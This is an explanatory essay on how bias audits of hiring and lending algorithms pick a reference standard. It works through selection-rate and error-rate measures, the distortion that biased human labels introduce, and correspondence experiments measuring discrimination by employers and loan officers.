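# Can human judgement and human-built tools serve as reference standards for bias audits?

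## What does a bias audit compare an algorithm with?

Lenders use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, and employers use them to help decide which applications a recruiter will read. A bias audit tests whether such a system treats groups of people differently in a way that needs justification. The groups are usually ones that discrimination law protects, such as racial groups or the sexes. An earlier form of the practice comes from social science. Balakrishnan recounts in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2022) that activist researchers ran audit studies in the 1940s and 1950s to draw attention to discrimination that no statute yet prohibited, and later researchers sent employers applications from fictitious people.

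Audits of algorithms have no settled method. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* contrasts two audits of hiring software. An auditor of the vendor HireVue read the documentation for a single assessment, while academics auditing the vendor pymetrics examined data, source code and seven models. Any audit, however thorough, needs a reference standard, meaning something to compare the algorithm's decisions with.

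The reference standard in a bias audit can contain very little, as an audit from March 2026 shows. Eightfold AI sells employers a model that rates a candidate's fit for a job from zero to five stars. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of such tools, and Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) reports figures that the company calculated and the auditing firm BABL AI checked. The audit measured the share of each group that scored at or above the median for all candidates, which was 62.8 per cent for women and 60.5 per cent for men. Both shares can exceed half because scores move in half-star steps, so many candidates can tie at the median. Dividing the men's share by the women's gives about 0.96, and the model passed.

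The audit compares these numbers only with each other. The calculation did not require knowing which candidates could do the job, and it used neither recruiters' decisions nor anyone's later performance. It also left out some 75 million records, about three-quarters of the total, because the candidate's gender was unknown.

### Where human judgement comes in

Other audits compare an algorithm with labels, the recorded answers that the audit treats as correct, such as "called back" or "repaid". In hiring, these answers often come from a person, and the same records may be used both to train an algorithm and to test it. Pymetrics, for example, has applicants play online games and builds models that judge them by how they play. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the employer picks at least 50 current employees in a role as examples of good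 candidates, while random profiles from the company's database serve as examples of bad ones. A "good candidate" is therefore someone who plays like the people this employer already hired and chose as examples. An auditor who used the same records as labels would be testing the model against the employer's past choices.

An audit can also compare an algorithm with a human baseline, which is the set of decisions people make on the same or similar cases. The auditor doesn't have to assume that these decisions are correct. Even if recruiters are wrong half the time, it is still worth knowing whether the algorithm leaves a smaller gap between groups than they do.

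Somebody also has to design the audit's measuring tool. In June 2026 BABL AI audited another Eightfold product, an automated interviewer that questions candidates aloud, transcribes their answers and scores the transcript. Eightfold had too few real interviews with candidates of known race. According to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), the company therefore had a language model play 238 candidates for each racial group, in personas such as "anxious" and "evasive", and signalled race only through the candidate's name. The share scoring at or above the median was similar across the groups, ranging from 65.1 to 67.6 per cent.

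The tie is decent evidence that names have little effect on the scores, but weak evidence about real candidates, whose race tends to correlate with where they studied, where they have worked and how they talk. Balakrishnan raises this objection to fictitious applicants in general. It is especially strong for spoken interviews, because speech recognition has shown clear biases against African Americans, as Brookings notes, and a test that varies only names cannot detect transcription errors. BABL AI passed the product but drew special attention to the limits of the set-up.

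Recorded outcomes can depend less on human judgement. Whether a borrower repays, for example, does not depend on a loan officer's opinion. US guidelines on hiring tests also use outcomes. The EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, accepts data showing that a test correlates with important elements of job performance as evidence that the test is valid. But supervisors often measure that performance, and Brookings warns that performance reviews and salaries can reflect a workplace's historical biases as well as skill. Repayment is more objective, but the data exist only for people whom a lender chose to accept.

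In some fields there may be no independent fact to record. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a paper on the European Union's AI law, gives the example of courts, where the only check on the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure. Whether an applicant was "qualified" is probably easier to check independently than a verdict, but harder than whether a loan was repaid.

### The measures, on one table of applicants

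Suppose an employer has 200 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. A panel of experienced recruiters labels each applicant qualified or unqualified. An algorithm, which does not see the labels, selects some of the applicants for interview.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled qualified | 60 | 40 |
| Labelled qualified and selected | 48 | 32 |
| Labelled unqualified | 40 | 60 |
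| Labelled unqualified and selected | 4 | 6 |
| All selected | 52 | 38 |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who are approved, recommended or called back. In group A it is 52 per cent, and in group B it is 38 per cent. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for B it is 38/52, or 0.73. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. For tools that score applicants without selecting any, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median. Eightfold reported roughly this measure.

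An auditor would also want to know whether chance could explain the gap. Bommasani and colleagues use a standard test, which divides the difference in selection rates by its standard error. The pooled selection rate is 90/200, or 0.45, so the result is

z = 0.14 / √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 1.99,

just over the conventional cut-off of 1.96. With 50 applicants in each group and the same rates, z would be 1.41, and the gap would not count as statistically significant.

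The remaining measures use the recruiters' labels. The false positive rate is the share of cases labelled negative that the algorithm selects. It is 10 per cent in both groups (4 of 40 in group A and 6 of 60 in group B). The false negative rate is the share of cases labelled positive that the algorithm rejects. It is 20 per cent in both groups (12 of 60 in group A and 8 of 40 in group B). A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score are equally likely to have a positive label, whichever group they belong to. This algorithm has only two scores, "select" and "reject". Of the people it selects, 92 per cent in group A and 84 per cent in group B are labelled "qualified", so it is not calibrated across groups.

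The same decisions therefore fail the four-fifths rule, have perfectly equal error rates and fail on calibration. The conflict comes from the labels, which mark 60 per cent of group A as qualified and 40 per cent of group B. If p is that share, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, then the share of selected people who carry the label "qualified" is

p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR].

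If the groups have equal error rates but different values of p, this value also differs between them for any algorithm that selects some qualified people and makes some false positives. An auditor has to choose which equality matters. Two of the options are equal selection rates, usually called statistical parity, and equal error rates, usually called equalized odds (Ferrara, 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*).

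If the employer loses the labels, the selection rates and the impact ratio do not change, because calculating them does not require labels. But nobody can calculate the error rates or the calibration. If the employer has the labels but they are wrong, the error rates and the calibration will be wrong too, while the selection rates stay the same.

To illustrate its formulas, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection imagines an employer whose tool scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 64.2 per cent of Hispanic applicants and 37.5 per cent of white applicants score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.58. The calculation uses no labels, so it doesn't test whether culture fit has anything to do with the job.

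The answer also depends on which applications the auditor pools. Across some four million applications that pymetrics screened, Bommasani and colleagues found selection rates of 58.3 per cent for white applicants and 52.5 per cent for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, comfortably above the 0.8 threshold. They then tested each position separately. In 10.62 per cent of positions, the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. They compare this to a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still select men and women at the same overall rate. Eightfold's published ratios also pool millions of assessments, so they cannot rule out the same pattern.

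### Treatment and impact in law

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of the group they belong to, as when a recruiter rejects applications because they come from women. It depends on how the decision is made, so it can persist even when selection rates are equal. Ferrara points out that this can happen when a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. An employer can defend such a policy by showing that it measures what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, calls the question of whether a policy does so "evergreen".

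A disparate impact inquiry thus uses both sorts of measure in turn. A low impact ratio flags a possible problem, and calculating it requires no labels. Justifying the procedure then usually takes evidence about job performance, which does require labels. The EEOC guidelines follow this order, treating a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or meets certain alternative conditions. They also treat 0.8 as a rough threshold. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small or a recruiting drive has made the applicant pool atypical. In the Eightfold audit no ratio fell below 0.8, so the question of validity did not arise.

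The guidelines may be rescinded. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. In October a proposal to rescind them was before the White House, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding them would not end disparate impact liability, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses.

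### If people are biased

Suppose recruiters undervalue applicants from group B, and an algorithm reproduces their decisions exactly. An auditor who uses those decisions as the labels will find no errors in either group. If someone then improves the algorithm so that it also selects the good applicants from group B whom the recruiters passed over, the auditor will count each correction as a false positive. All of these false positives fall in group B, so the fairer algorithm fails the audit that the biased one passed. If people are biased, then, an algorithm's level of agreement with them cannot show whether it is fair.

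Collecting more decisions from the same people does not help an audit detect the bias they share with the algorithm. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which is about AI systems that grade other AI systems, shows why algebraically. If b is the systematic bias of the judge who shaped a system, the audit's own error includes a term λb, where λ measures how far the auditor shares that bias. λ is 0 if the auditor's errors are unrelated to b, and 1 if auditor and judge are the same. The same algebra can be applied to hiring. An algorithm that has learned the recruiters' bias is off by b, and the labels used to audit it are off by λb plus noise, so the audit can detect only the difference, (1 − λ)b. If the recruiters mark group B down by 10 points, labels from people who share half of that bias will reveal 5 points of it, and labels from the same recruiters will reveal none. Averaging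 over more applicants reduces the noise but does not change λb. The auditor also cannot estimate λ from the labels alone, because that requires another reference whose errors are unrelated to b.

Many standard fairness metrics are open to this objection. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New approach needed to address bias in machine learning and AI systems* reports that researchers there classed 13 of 20 metrics as "bias preserving", because using them takes existing inequalities for granted. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, recommends "bias transforming" metrics instead. The damage a bias-preserving metric does in an audit depends on how unfair the existing decisions are.

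Comparing selection rates across groups avoids the problem of shared error because it doesn't use human judgements as the correct answers. But it assumes that groups should be selected at about the same rate unless somebody can explain the difference, and people can disagree about that too. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes a hypothetical vendor whose fairness standard is a minimum selection rate for minority groups, and leaves open whether the employer's staff who oversee the tool would have to follow it.

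Two questions follow from the argument. The first is whether the reference is valid, meaning that "called back" or "repaid" records what the auditor takes it to record, and does so equally well for each group. The second is whether the algorithm does better than the people who would otherwise decide. According to Brookings, the second question matters because hiring was biased before algorithms arrived, so the older process is not automatically better.

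Answering one question does not answer the other. Suppose the employer's hiring managers, deciding without the algorithm, would have selected 55 people from group A and 33 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.6. The algorithm's ratio of 0.73 is closer to parity, even if the panel's labels are worthless. If the labels proved sound, they would confirm that the algorithm's error rates are equal for the two groups, but the managers' error rates would remain unknown until someone measured them on the same applicants.

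Few studies compare recruiters and algorithms on the same applicants. Bommasani and colleagues cite their own figure of 10.62 per cent of positions alongside an experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of positions. The 7 per cent comes from fictitious applications that the researchers made equally appealing, whereas the 10.62 per cent comes from real applicants, who may have differed in many ways. Some employers in the experiment probably used screening algorithms too. Nobody can tell from these two figures whether recruiters or pymetrics treated Black applicants worse.

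## How does a biased human label distort an audit?

The label "called back" records what an employer did with an application, but an auditor usually wants it to stand for something else, such as whether the applicant deserved a callback. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025) write y for the observed label and y* for the label that a process without discrimination would have produced. Employers' files contain y, but nobody has records of y*, so auditors can only argue about how much the two differ and for which applicants.

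Label bias means that recruiters' mistakes fall more heavily on one group. Mistakes that fall evenly on everyone only make the labels noisy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures label bias with a "flip factor", the share of a disadvantaged group's deserving members who are labelled negative.

### Two hundred applicants

Suppose groups A and B each send an employer 100 applications, and 50 applicants in each group are qualified. The recruiters accept all 50 qualified applicants from A but only 30 of the 50 from B, and they accept nobody who is unqualified. The flip factor for B is 20/50, or 0.4. The auditor doesn't know this, because he or she sees only 50 positive labels in A and 30 in B, and cannot tell the 20 qualified applicants rejected from B from the 50 unqualified ones.

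Now take two algorithms. One copies the recruiters' decisions exactly. The other is perfect: it selects every qualified applicant and nobody else.

| | Copy of the recruiters | Perfect algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from A and B | 50 and 30 | 50 and 50 |
| Impact ratio for B | 0.6 | 1 |
| Measured false positive rate, A and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 20/70 (29%) |
| Measured false negative rate, A and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
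| True false negative rate, A and B | 0 and 20/50 (40%) | 0 and 0 |
| Measured accuracy | 100% | 90% |

The copy passes the error-rate checks, and only its impact ratio indicates a problem. The perfect algorithm's 20 extra selections all count as false positives, so the auditor would conclude that it favours group B. The employer could close the measured gap by rejecting those 20 people again, but the perfect algorithm would then make the same decisions as the copy.

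An algorithm that ignores the applications and draws 40 names from each group at random would do better in this audit than the perfect one. On average, both groups would have a false positive rate of 40 per cent and a false negative rate of 60 per cent, and the impact ratio would be 1. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on AI résumé screening, uses the term "Illusion of Neutrality" for tools that look unbiased because they are bad at the task. Biased labels strengthen this illusion because they raise the false positive rate of an algorithm that finds qualified people whom the recruiters missed.

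### Which way each measure moves

Most algorithms are neither perfect nor exact copies. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, work out the general case for the risk scores that US courts use, where the records show arrests but the court cares about offences. Their algebra carries over to hiring. Let h be the share of the 20 wrongly rejected applicants whom the algorithm selects. The auditor's false positive rate for group B mixes these people with the 50 who really are unqualified:

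measured FPR = (50 × true FPR + 20 × h) / 70.

The measured rate is therefore too high whenever h is larger than the true false positive rate. This will usually be so, since any useful algorithm selects qualified people more often than unqualified ones. For false negatives the mixing runs the other way:

true FNR = (30 × measured FNR + 20 × (1 − h)) / 50.

Here the measured rate is too low if the algorithm rejects a larger share of the applicants whom the recruiters wrongly rejected than of the 30 whom they accepted. Fogliato and colleagues expect this in practice, because the opposite would require the algorithm to be better at spotting the positive cases that the labels miss than the ones they record. Measured precision, the share of selected people who carry a positive label, can be too low but not too high, because missing positive labels can only reduce the number of successes counted.

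Suppose an algorithm selects 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 10 per cent of unqualified ones in both A and B, and treats the 20 mislabelled applicants like any other qualified applicants. It is equally accurate for both groups. Measured against the recruiters' labels, however, its false positive rate is 10 per cent in A and 30 per cent in B (21 of 70), and its precision is 89 per cent in A and 53 per cent in B. Its false negative rate is 20 per cent in both groups, which happens to match the true rate.

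Now suppose the algorithm has learned some of the recruiters' preferences and selects only 5 of the 20, with everything else unchanged. The measured false negative rate in B is still 20 per cent, the same as in A. The true rate is 42 per cent, so the algorithm misses qualified applicants from B about twice as often as those from A. An auditor would see equal false negative rates and a slightly higher false positive rate in B (14 per cent against 10), and would probably conclude that the algorithm did not disadvantage B.

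| Measure for group B | Error when qualified members of B carry negative labels |
|---|---|
| Selection rate, impact ratio | None |
| False positive rate | Too high, unless the algorithm selects the wrongly rejected no more often than the unqualified |
| False negative rate | Too low if the algorithm passes over the same people as the recruiters; correct if it treats them like other qualified applicants |
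| Precision | Too low, unless the algorithm selects none of the wrongly rejected |

All the errors in the right-hand column make the algorithm look more favourable to group B than it is. There are exceptions for single measures, but Fogliato and colleagues prove a limit on them. If an algorithm selects a larger share of the positive labels than of the negative ones, the audit can't understate its false positive rate while overstating its false negative rate.

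Fogliato and colleagues also tried this on COMPAS, a commercial risk score at the centre of a long dispute about race. ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. One reply was that different reoffending rates caused the gap. Fogliato and colleagues supposed instead that white defendants reoffended as often as black defendants, but that the police caught fewer of them. Under most assumptions about which white defendants had escaped arrest, the disparities were larger than ProPublica had measured.

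The false negative rate is more robust than the false positive rate if the recruiters' mistakes are random. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, model a firm that sets its cut-off scores from old records, in which an earlier decision-maker missed a fixed share of qualified people in the disadvantaged group, whatever their scores. If the firm equalises selection rates or false negative rates on those records, they are also equal under the true labels, but equalised false positive rates are not. This result requires the misses to be unrelated to score. If recruiters reject people from B mainly when the CV shows a career break, an algorithm can learn that pattern, and the false negative rate becomes misleading too.

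Recruiters can also err by favouring group A. Suppose they judge B correctly but also accept 10 unqualified people from A, so that A has 60 positive labels. The perfect algorithm rejects those 10, so its measured false negative rate is 10/60, or 17 per cent, in A and zero in B. When recruiters undervalue B, the distortion is in B's false positive rate instead, but the perfect algorithm again appears to be biased against A.

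Checking any of this on real data requires the true labels, which aren't available in hiring. Ceccon and colleagues get around this by flipping labels only in the training data and testing against the original labels. This is a sensible way to study how label bias affects an algorithm, but an auditor who has only the flipped labels can't use it.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) directly compares measured gaps between groups with true ones. It studies algorithms that trace the outline of an object, and scores them by how much the traced area overlaps with the labelled one. The researchers corrupted the labels but kept clean copies. On one dataset, when they raised the level of corruption from 50 to 75 per cent, the measured gap shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0. An auditor without the clean labels would have reported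 a small improvement. The measured gap was too large at the lower level of corruption and too small at the higher one, so the direction of the error in hiring measures may not carry over to every other kind of score.

### Callbacks from an experiment on age

Ordinary application files can't show how far callbacks depart from y*, because the groups may differ in their qualifications. Sariola and colleagues therefore used data from a correspondence experiment, in which researchers send employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in a signal of group membership. In this experiment, Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 US cities. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. The callback rate was 18 per cent lower for the middle-aged group than for the youngest, and 35 per cent lower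 for the oldest than for the youngest.

Sariola and colleagues merged the two older groups, which gave callback rates of 19 per cent for younger applicants and 14 per cent for older ones. They then trained two kinds of classifier to predict callbacks: a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a neural network. Each classifier selected the 16 per cent of applicants with the highest scores, to match the employers' overall callback rate. They measured fairness as the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive number indicates bias against older people.

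The study tested a common remedy, randomly deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate. Measured against the employers' real callbacks, the resulting random forest had a gap of −3.1 percentage points, a slight lean towards older applicants. Measured against repaired labels, the gap was +4.2 points, in favour of younger applicants. The neural network's gap on the repaired labels was +9.5 points, the source of the paper's headline figure of a hidden disparity of roughly 10 per cent. In a version of the data altered so that employers discriminated about twice as much, the random forest's gap was −3.8 points on the employers' labels and +13.3 on the repaired ones.

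The repair requires deciding how many labels to change and which ones. The first step is to train a random forest to predict callbacks from the résumé and the applicant's age. For every application in the test data, this model makes one prediction with the age set to "younger" and another with it set to "older". The difference estimates how much youth helps that application. If the model predicts a 22 per cent chance of a callback for the younger version and 15 per cent for the older, the estimate is 7 percentage points.

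The procedure then finds the younger applicant with a callback who benefited most from being young, and changes that applicant's label to "no callback". It also changes one older applicant's label from "no callback" to "callback". It repeats both steps until the two callback rates are equal. On the full dataset, about 408 rounds would bring both rates to 15.6 per cent.

Sariola and colleagues use round numbers to show how much this can matter. A classifier is tested on 100 younger and 100 older applicants who received no callback. It selects 30 of the younger and 20 of the older, so the gap in false positive rates is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The repair removes callbacks from 20 younger applicants, 15 of whom the classifier had selected, which raises the younger rate to 45/120, or 0.375. It also gives callbacks to 20 older applicants, 15 of whom the classifier had selected, which lowers the older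 rate to 5/80, or 0.0625. The gap is now 0.3125.

Much of that increase comes from assuming that the classifier selected 15 of each 20. If it had selected only 5 of each 20, the repaired gap would be 0.29 − 0.19, or about 0.10, the same as before the repair. If it had selected none of them, both rates would be 0.25 and there would be no gap. The assumption that a classifier trained on biased callbacks would select three-quarters of the older people whom employers had wrongly turned down is also a little odd. The illustration proves that label bias can hide a large gap, but it is little help in estimating how often this happens.

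### Can the repair be trusted?

Randomisation is a good reason to make the callback rates equal. The experimenters wrote comparable résumés for older and younger applicants, so employers who ignored age would have called both groups back equally often. But randomisation does not show what the common rate should be. The repair removes as many callbacks as it adds, while employers without age bias might have called back more older applicants without calling back fewer younger ones.

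The choice of which labels to change is much weaker, because it depends on a model. A random forest trained on these data has an area under the curve of about 0.58, which means that it ranks an applicant who got a callback above one who didn't 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The repair relies on the difference between two predictions of this quality. The printed algorithm also selects the older applicants for whom age made the least difference, although the paper's reasoning calls for those for whom it made the most. This may be a misprint. Sariola and colleagues warn that the repair may introduce new biases depending on which labels it changes, and that they have no independent measure of applicant quality to check it against.

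The reported sizes are also hard to reconcile with the procedure. If the repair stops once callback rates are equal, it can shift the gap in false positive rates by at most the original difference in callback rates divided by the share of applicants left without a callback. That is 0.046/0.844, or about 5.5 points, but the random forest's gap moved by 7.3. Either the repair changed more labels than the description implies, or something else differed between the two measurements. A shift of 5.5 points would still turn −3.1 positive, so the reversal is believable, but the 10 per cent figure is less so.

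Real applicants' qualifications aren't randomised. Sariola and colleagues also imitated this, by discarding applications until, in the most extreme case, 90 per cent of the younger applicants listed Spanish as a skill and only 10 per cent of the older ones did. Employers in the experiment tended to prefer Spanish speakers. In this case, the neural network trained with the common remedy had a gap of −11 points on the employers' labels, which looks like discrimination against the young. On the repaired labels, the gap was +27 points, against the old. The random forest's gap was −8 points on the employers' labels and +14.5 on the repaired ones.

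This reversal is the most dramatic result in the paper and probably the least secure. Once younger applicants are far more likely to speak Spanish, randomisation no longer implies equal callback rates, but the repair still imposes them. If Spanish is useful in these jobs, the repair removes some real differences in qualifications. A movement of 38 points is also far too large for the procedure as described, because it would need callback rates about 32 points apart, but employers called back only 16 per cent of applicants overall.

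When labels are known to be biased, a standard check can show a small bias in favour of the group that employers discriminated against, and a plausible correction can reverse that finding. The evidence comes from one experiment on age discrimination in four kinds of entry-level job.

### Metrics that a perfect copy always passes

In the example of 200 applicants, the algorithm that copied the recruiters passed every test that used their labels. Wachter and colleagues call a fairness metric bias preserving if an algorithm that reproduces its labels without error is guaranteed to satisfy it. To classify a metric, they replace the algorithm's decision with the label and check whether the equation becomes trivially true. The equation for equal false positive rates does, because a perfect copy selects nobody with a negative label and the rate is therefore zero in every group. The equation for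 equal selection rates does not, because it then requires the groups to have equal shares of positive labels, and the shares in the example are 50 and 30 per cent.

They classified 20 metrics from a 2018 survey. Eleven are bias preserving outright, including equal error rates, equal precision, equal accuracy and calibration. Two more are bias preserving only if a perfect copy of the labels can predict every label without knowing the protected attribute, such as race or sex. One of these metrics forbids the algorithm to use the attribute, and the other requires that changing the attribute never change the decision. The remaining seven are bias transforming, and include equal selection rates and several metrics built on models of cause and effect.

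The definition is clear and easy to apply, but it covers only perfect copies and doesn't measure how badly a metric misleads when the copy is imperfect. Equal false negative rates count as bias preserving, yet they still held despite the label errors in Liao and Naghizadeh's model. The two results are compatible because a perfect copy rejects everyone whom the recruiters wrongly rejected, whereas the algorithm in the model treats those people like other qualified people with the same scores. The metric is therefore reliable only if the algorithm hasn't learned the recruiters' bias, which is what the audit is supposed to find out.

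Wachter and colleagues accept both kinds of metric, including error rates, for diagnosis and testing, and recommend using as many as possible. But they object to building a bias-preserving metric into a system that makes decisions about people in fields with a history of unjustified inequality. They argue that EU law aims to reduce such inequality as well as to prevent new discrimination. A claimant who shows that past decisions were unequal would therefore have an initial case against a system designed to reproduce them, and whoever uses the system would have to justify it.

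### If the groups really differ

The usual objection to comparing selection rates is that it avoids bad labels only by ignoring qualifications. Suppose instead that only 30 of the 100 applicants from B are qualified, and the recruiters made no mistakes. The employer's files would be the same, with 50 acceptances from A and 30 from B. The copy would still have an impact ratio of 0.6, but it would now be the perfect algorithm. To select 40 people from each group, the employer would have to reject 10 qualified applicants from A and accept 10 unqualified ones from B.

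An auditor cannot distinguish the two situations using the acceptances alone. Comparing selection rates will flag the copy in both situations and comparing error rates will clear it in both, so each method is right in only one of them.

*Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems* (Sariola, 2025) describes a test of this problem using the same data on age. When one group of applicants was made more qualified than the other, popular methods for equalising outcomes "began to create discrimination". The account is a short summary without figures, so it supports the reply but doesn't show how large the effect is. Wachter and colleagues concede that equalising outcomes can also do harm in lending. If a bank must approve loans for every group at the same rate, and one group has lower salaries because of past discrimination, some of its members will receive loans they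 can't repay. The resulting bankruptcies could leave the group worse off.

Their preferred compromise is to compare selection rates among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose 60 applicants from A and 40 from B hold a professional licence, and an algorithm selects half of the licence holders in each group and nobody else. It selects 30 people from A and 20 from B, so the impact ratio is 0.67 overall but 1 among licence holders. If the job requires the licence, the second ratio seems a good answer to the charge of bias. If it doesn't, the comparison hides the requirement that is keeping people from B out.

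Someone has to decide which factors are relevant when comparing people, and Wachter and colleagues admit that developers may choose the ones that make their systems look fairer. They want the choice published so that outsiders can dispute it. The source of the factor also matters. An outsider can check whether an applicant holds a licence without asking the recruiters. But if the auditor compares people to whom the recruiters gave the same label, the test becomes equalized odds, and a system that reproduces the recruiters' labels perfectly will pass it however biased the recruiters were.

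## How biased are people who hire and lend, and how is it measured?

Researchers can test whether a name changes recruiters' decisions without knowing which applicants were qualified, though they would need to know that to count how often recruiters wrongly reject qualified people. Correspondence experiments, the source of the callbacks on age discussed above, are tests of this kind.

An employer discriminates if it would respond differently to the same application under a distinctively white name and a distinctively Black one. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) write Y(w) and Y(b) for the employer's response under each name, with 1 for a callback and 0 for none. Nobody observes both responses, because an employer who received the same application under two names would get suspicious. Researchers therefore send many applications and choose the name on each at random. The two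 groups of applications are then alike on average in every other respect, so the difference between their callback rates estimates the average of Y(w) − Y(b).

This calculation doesn't require knowing which applications deserved a callback. Whether 30 per cent or 60 per cent did, the share is the same under both sets of names, apart from chance, so it can't explain a gap in callback rates.

### 83,000 applications to 108 firms

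*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters, reports the largest US experiment of this kind. Between October 2019 and April 2021, they applied for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies, choosing up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county. They sent most vacancies eight applications, in pairs a day or two apart, with a white name on one application in each pair and a Black name on the other. They also drew ages, schools and work histories at random. They counted any attempt by the employer to make contact within 30 days.

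Employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is far too large to be chance in a sample of this size, but it is smaller than most earlier estimates. Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) cites the best-known earlier experiment, published 20 years before, in which white names received 50 per cent more callbacks. Part of the difference arises because employers in the newer study contacted far more applicants overall, and the same gap in points is a smaller proportion of a higher rate. Dividing 23.0 by 25.1 gives an impact ratio of 0.92, so these employers would have passed the four-fifths rule even though they demonstrably treated Black names worse on average.

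The average also conceals large differences between firms. Firms' measured gaps would differ somewhat even if all of them behaved identically, so Kline and colleagues subtracted the part due to sampling error:

variance of true gaps ≈ variance of measured gaps − average squared standard error.

The remaining standard deviation in firms' gaps was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for an estimated 46 per cent of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the least discriminatory fifth for under 5 per cent. The gap averaged 4.0 points among car dealers and related services but 0.9 points at two engineering services firms. Firms' gaps were also fairly stable over time, as estimates from the first three waves of applications had a correlation of 0.7 with the underlying gaps in the last two.

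The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, but the standard deviation between firms was 2.7 points. Clothing retailers favoured women by about 6 points, and two wholesalers of durable goods favoured men by about 3. Anyone who pooled the firms would have wrongly reported that employers ignored sex. An auditor who pools impact ratios when testing an algorithm can make the same mistake.

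Screening software may have made some of these decisions, but the gaps were similar whichever outside company ran a firm's hiring website. Kline and colleagues think this suggests that algorithms didn't cause the differences between firms. Gaps were much smaller at firms that made their callbacks from a few central phone numbers. This may be because central offices replace managers' discretion with rules, but the experimenters did not randomise how firms organise hiring.

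### What a name signals and what a callback leaves out

Employers may infer social class as well as race from a name. Parents' income and education vary among people with distinctively Black names, so if employers were inferring class, some of these names should get more callbacks than others. Kline and colleagues compared callback rates for individual names and could not detect any such differences within a race and sex. This is some evidence against class inference, but it isn't conclusive, because comparisons among Black names won't reveal whether employers associate every distinctively Black name with a poorer background than every white one. Whether employers are responding to race or class matters more for explaining their motives than for enforcing the law, since Kline and Walters expect courts to treat an employer's use of such names as a pretext for discrimination, even when the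 employer cares only about family background.

A callback is an early and minor success. The experiment covers cold applications for entry-level jobs from people with unremarkable qualifications, and it stops before the interview. Bias might be larger or smaller at later stages, or among much stronger or weaker applicants. Kline and colleagues therefore say that equal callbacks would not clear a firm of discrimination.

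### Loan officers

A similar experiment in mortgage lending measured an outcome even further from the final decision. For *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* (2016), Hanson, Hawley and colleagues emailed 5,181 US mortgage loan originators in 2012. Originators are licensed salespeople who advise borrowers and help with applications but don't approve loans. Each originator received two enquiries a week apart, from clients whose names signalled race and who mentioned a high credit score, a low one or none.

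The officers answered 68.3 per cent of the emails from white clients and 65.7 per cent of those from Black clients. They were also more likely to follow up with white clients (6.9 per cent against 5.2). Hanson and colleagues calculate that a Black name had about the same effect as a credit score 71 points lower. They divided the racial gap of 2.63 percentage points by the gap of 3.70 percentage points between clients with high and low credit scores, which were 100 points apart on average. This equivalent is less certain than the direction of the effect, because comparing how individual officers treated their two clients gives gaps of 1.81 and 4.03 percentage points, and an equivalent of only 45 credit-score points.

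In a newer US study, Conell-Price, Heck and Tibbitts (2024) of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sent pairs of Black and white testers into banks to ask about small business loans. Black testers were treated worse in two of the four areas examined. According to the CFPB, bank staff brought up products the tester hadn't asked about, such as credit cards and home equity loans, with 59 per cent of Black testers and 39 per cent of white ones. NCRC's *CFPB Study Confirms Advocates’ Findings* adds that the Black testers had stronger paperwork. But the pilot covered only two counties, and testers who meet a banker in person can differ in ways that paired emails can't. Lindquist (2025), in *Discrimination in Small Business Lending*, registered a much larger US experiment, with 115,200 planned observations, which is due to end in May 2027.

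*Racial Disparities* (2023) found that ethnic minority applicants on a lending platform in Singapore were 10.6 per cent less likely to receive an initial offer than otherwise identical Chinese applicants, and that the gap disappeared when the platform removed names. The removal was a policy change, not a randomised trial, but the researchers could see everything the lenders saw when they made initial offers.

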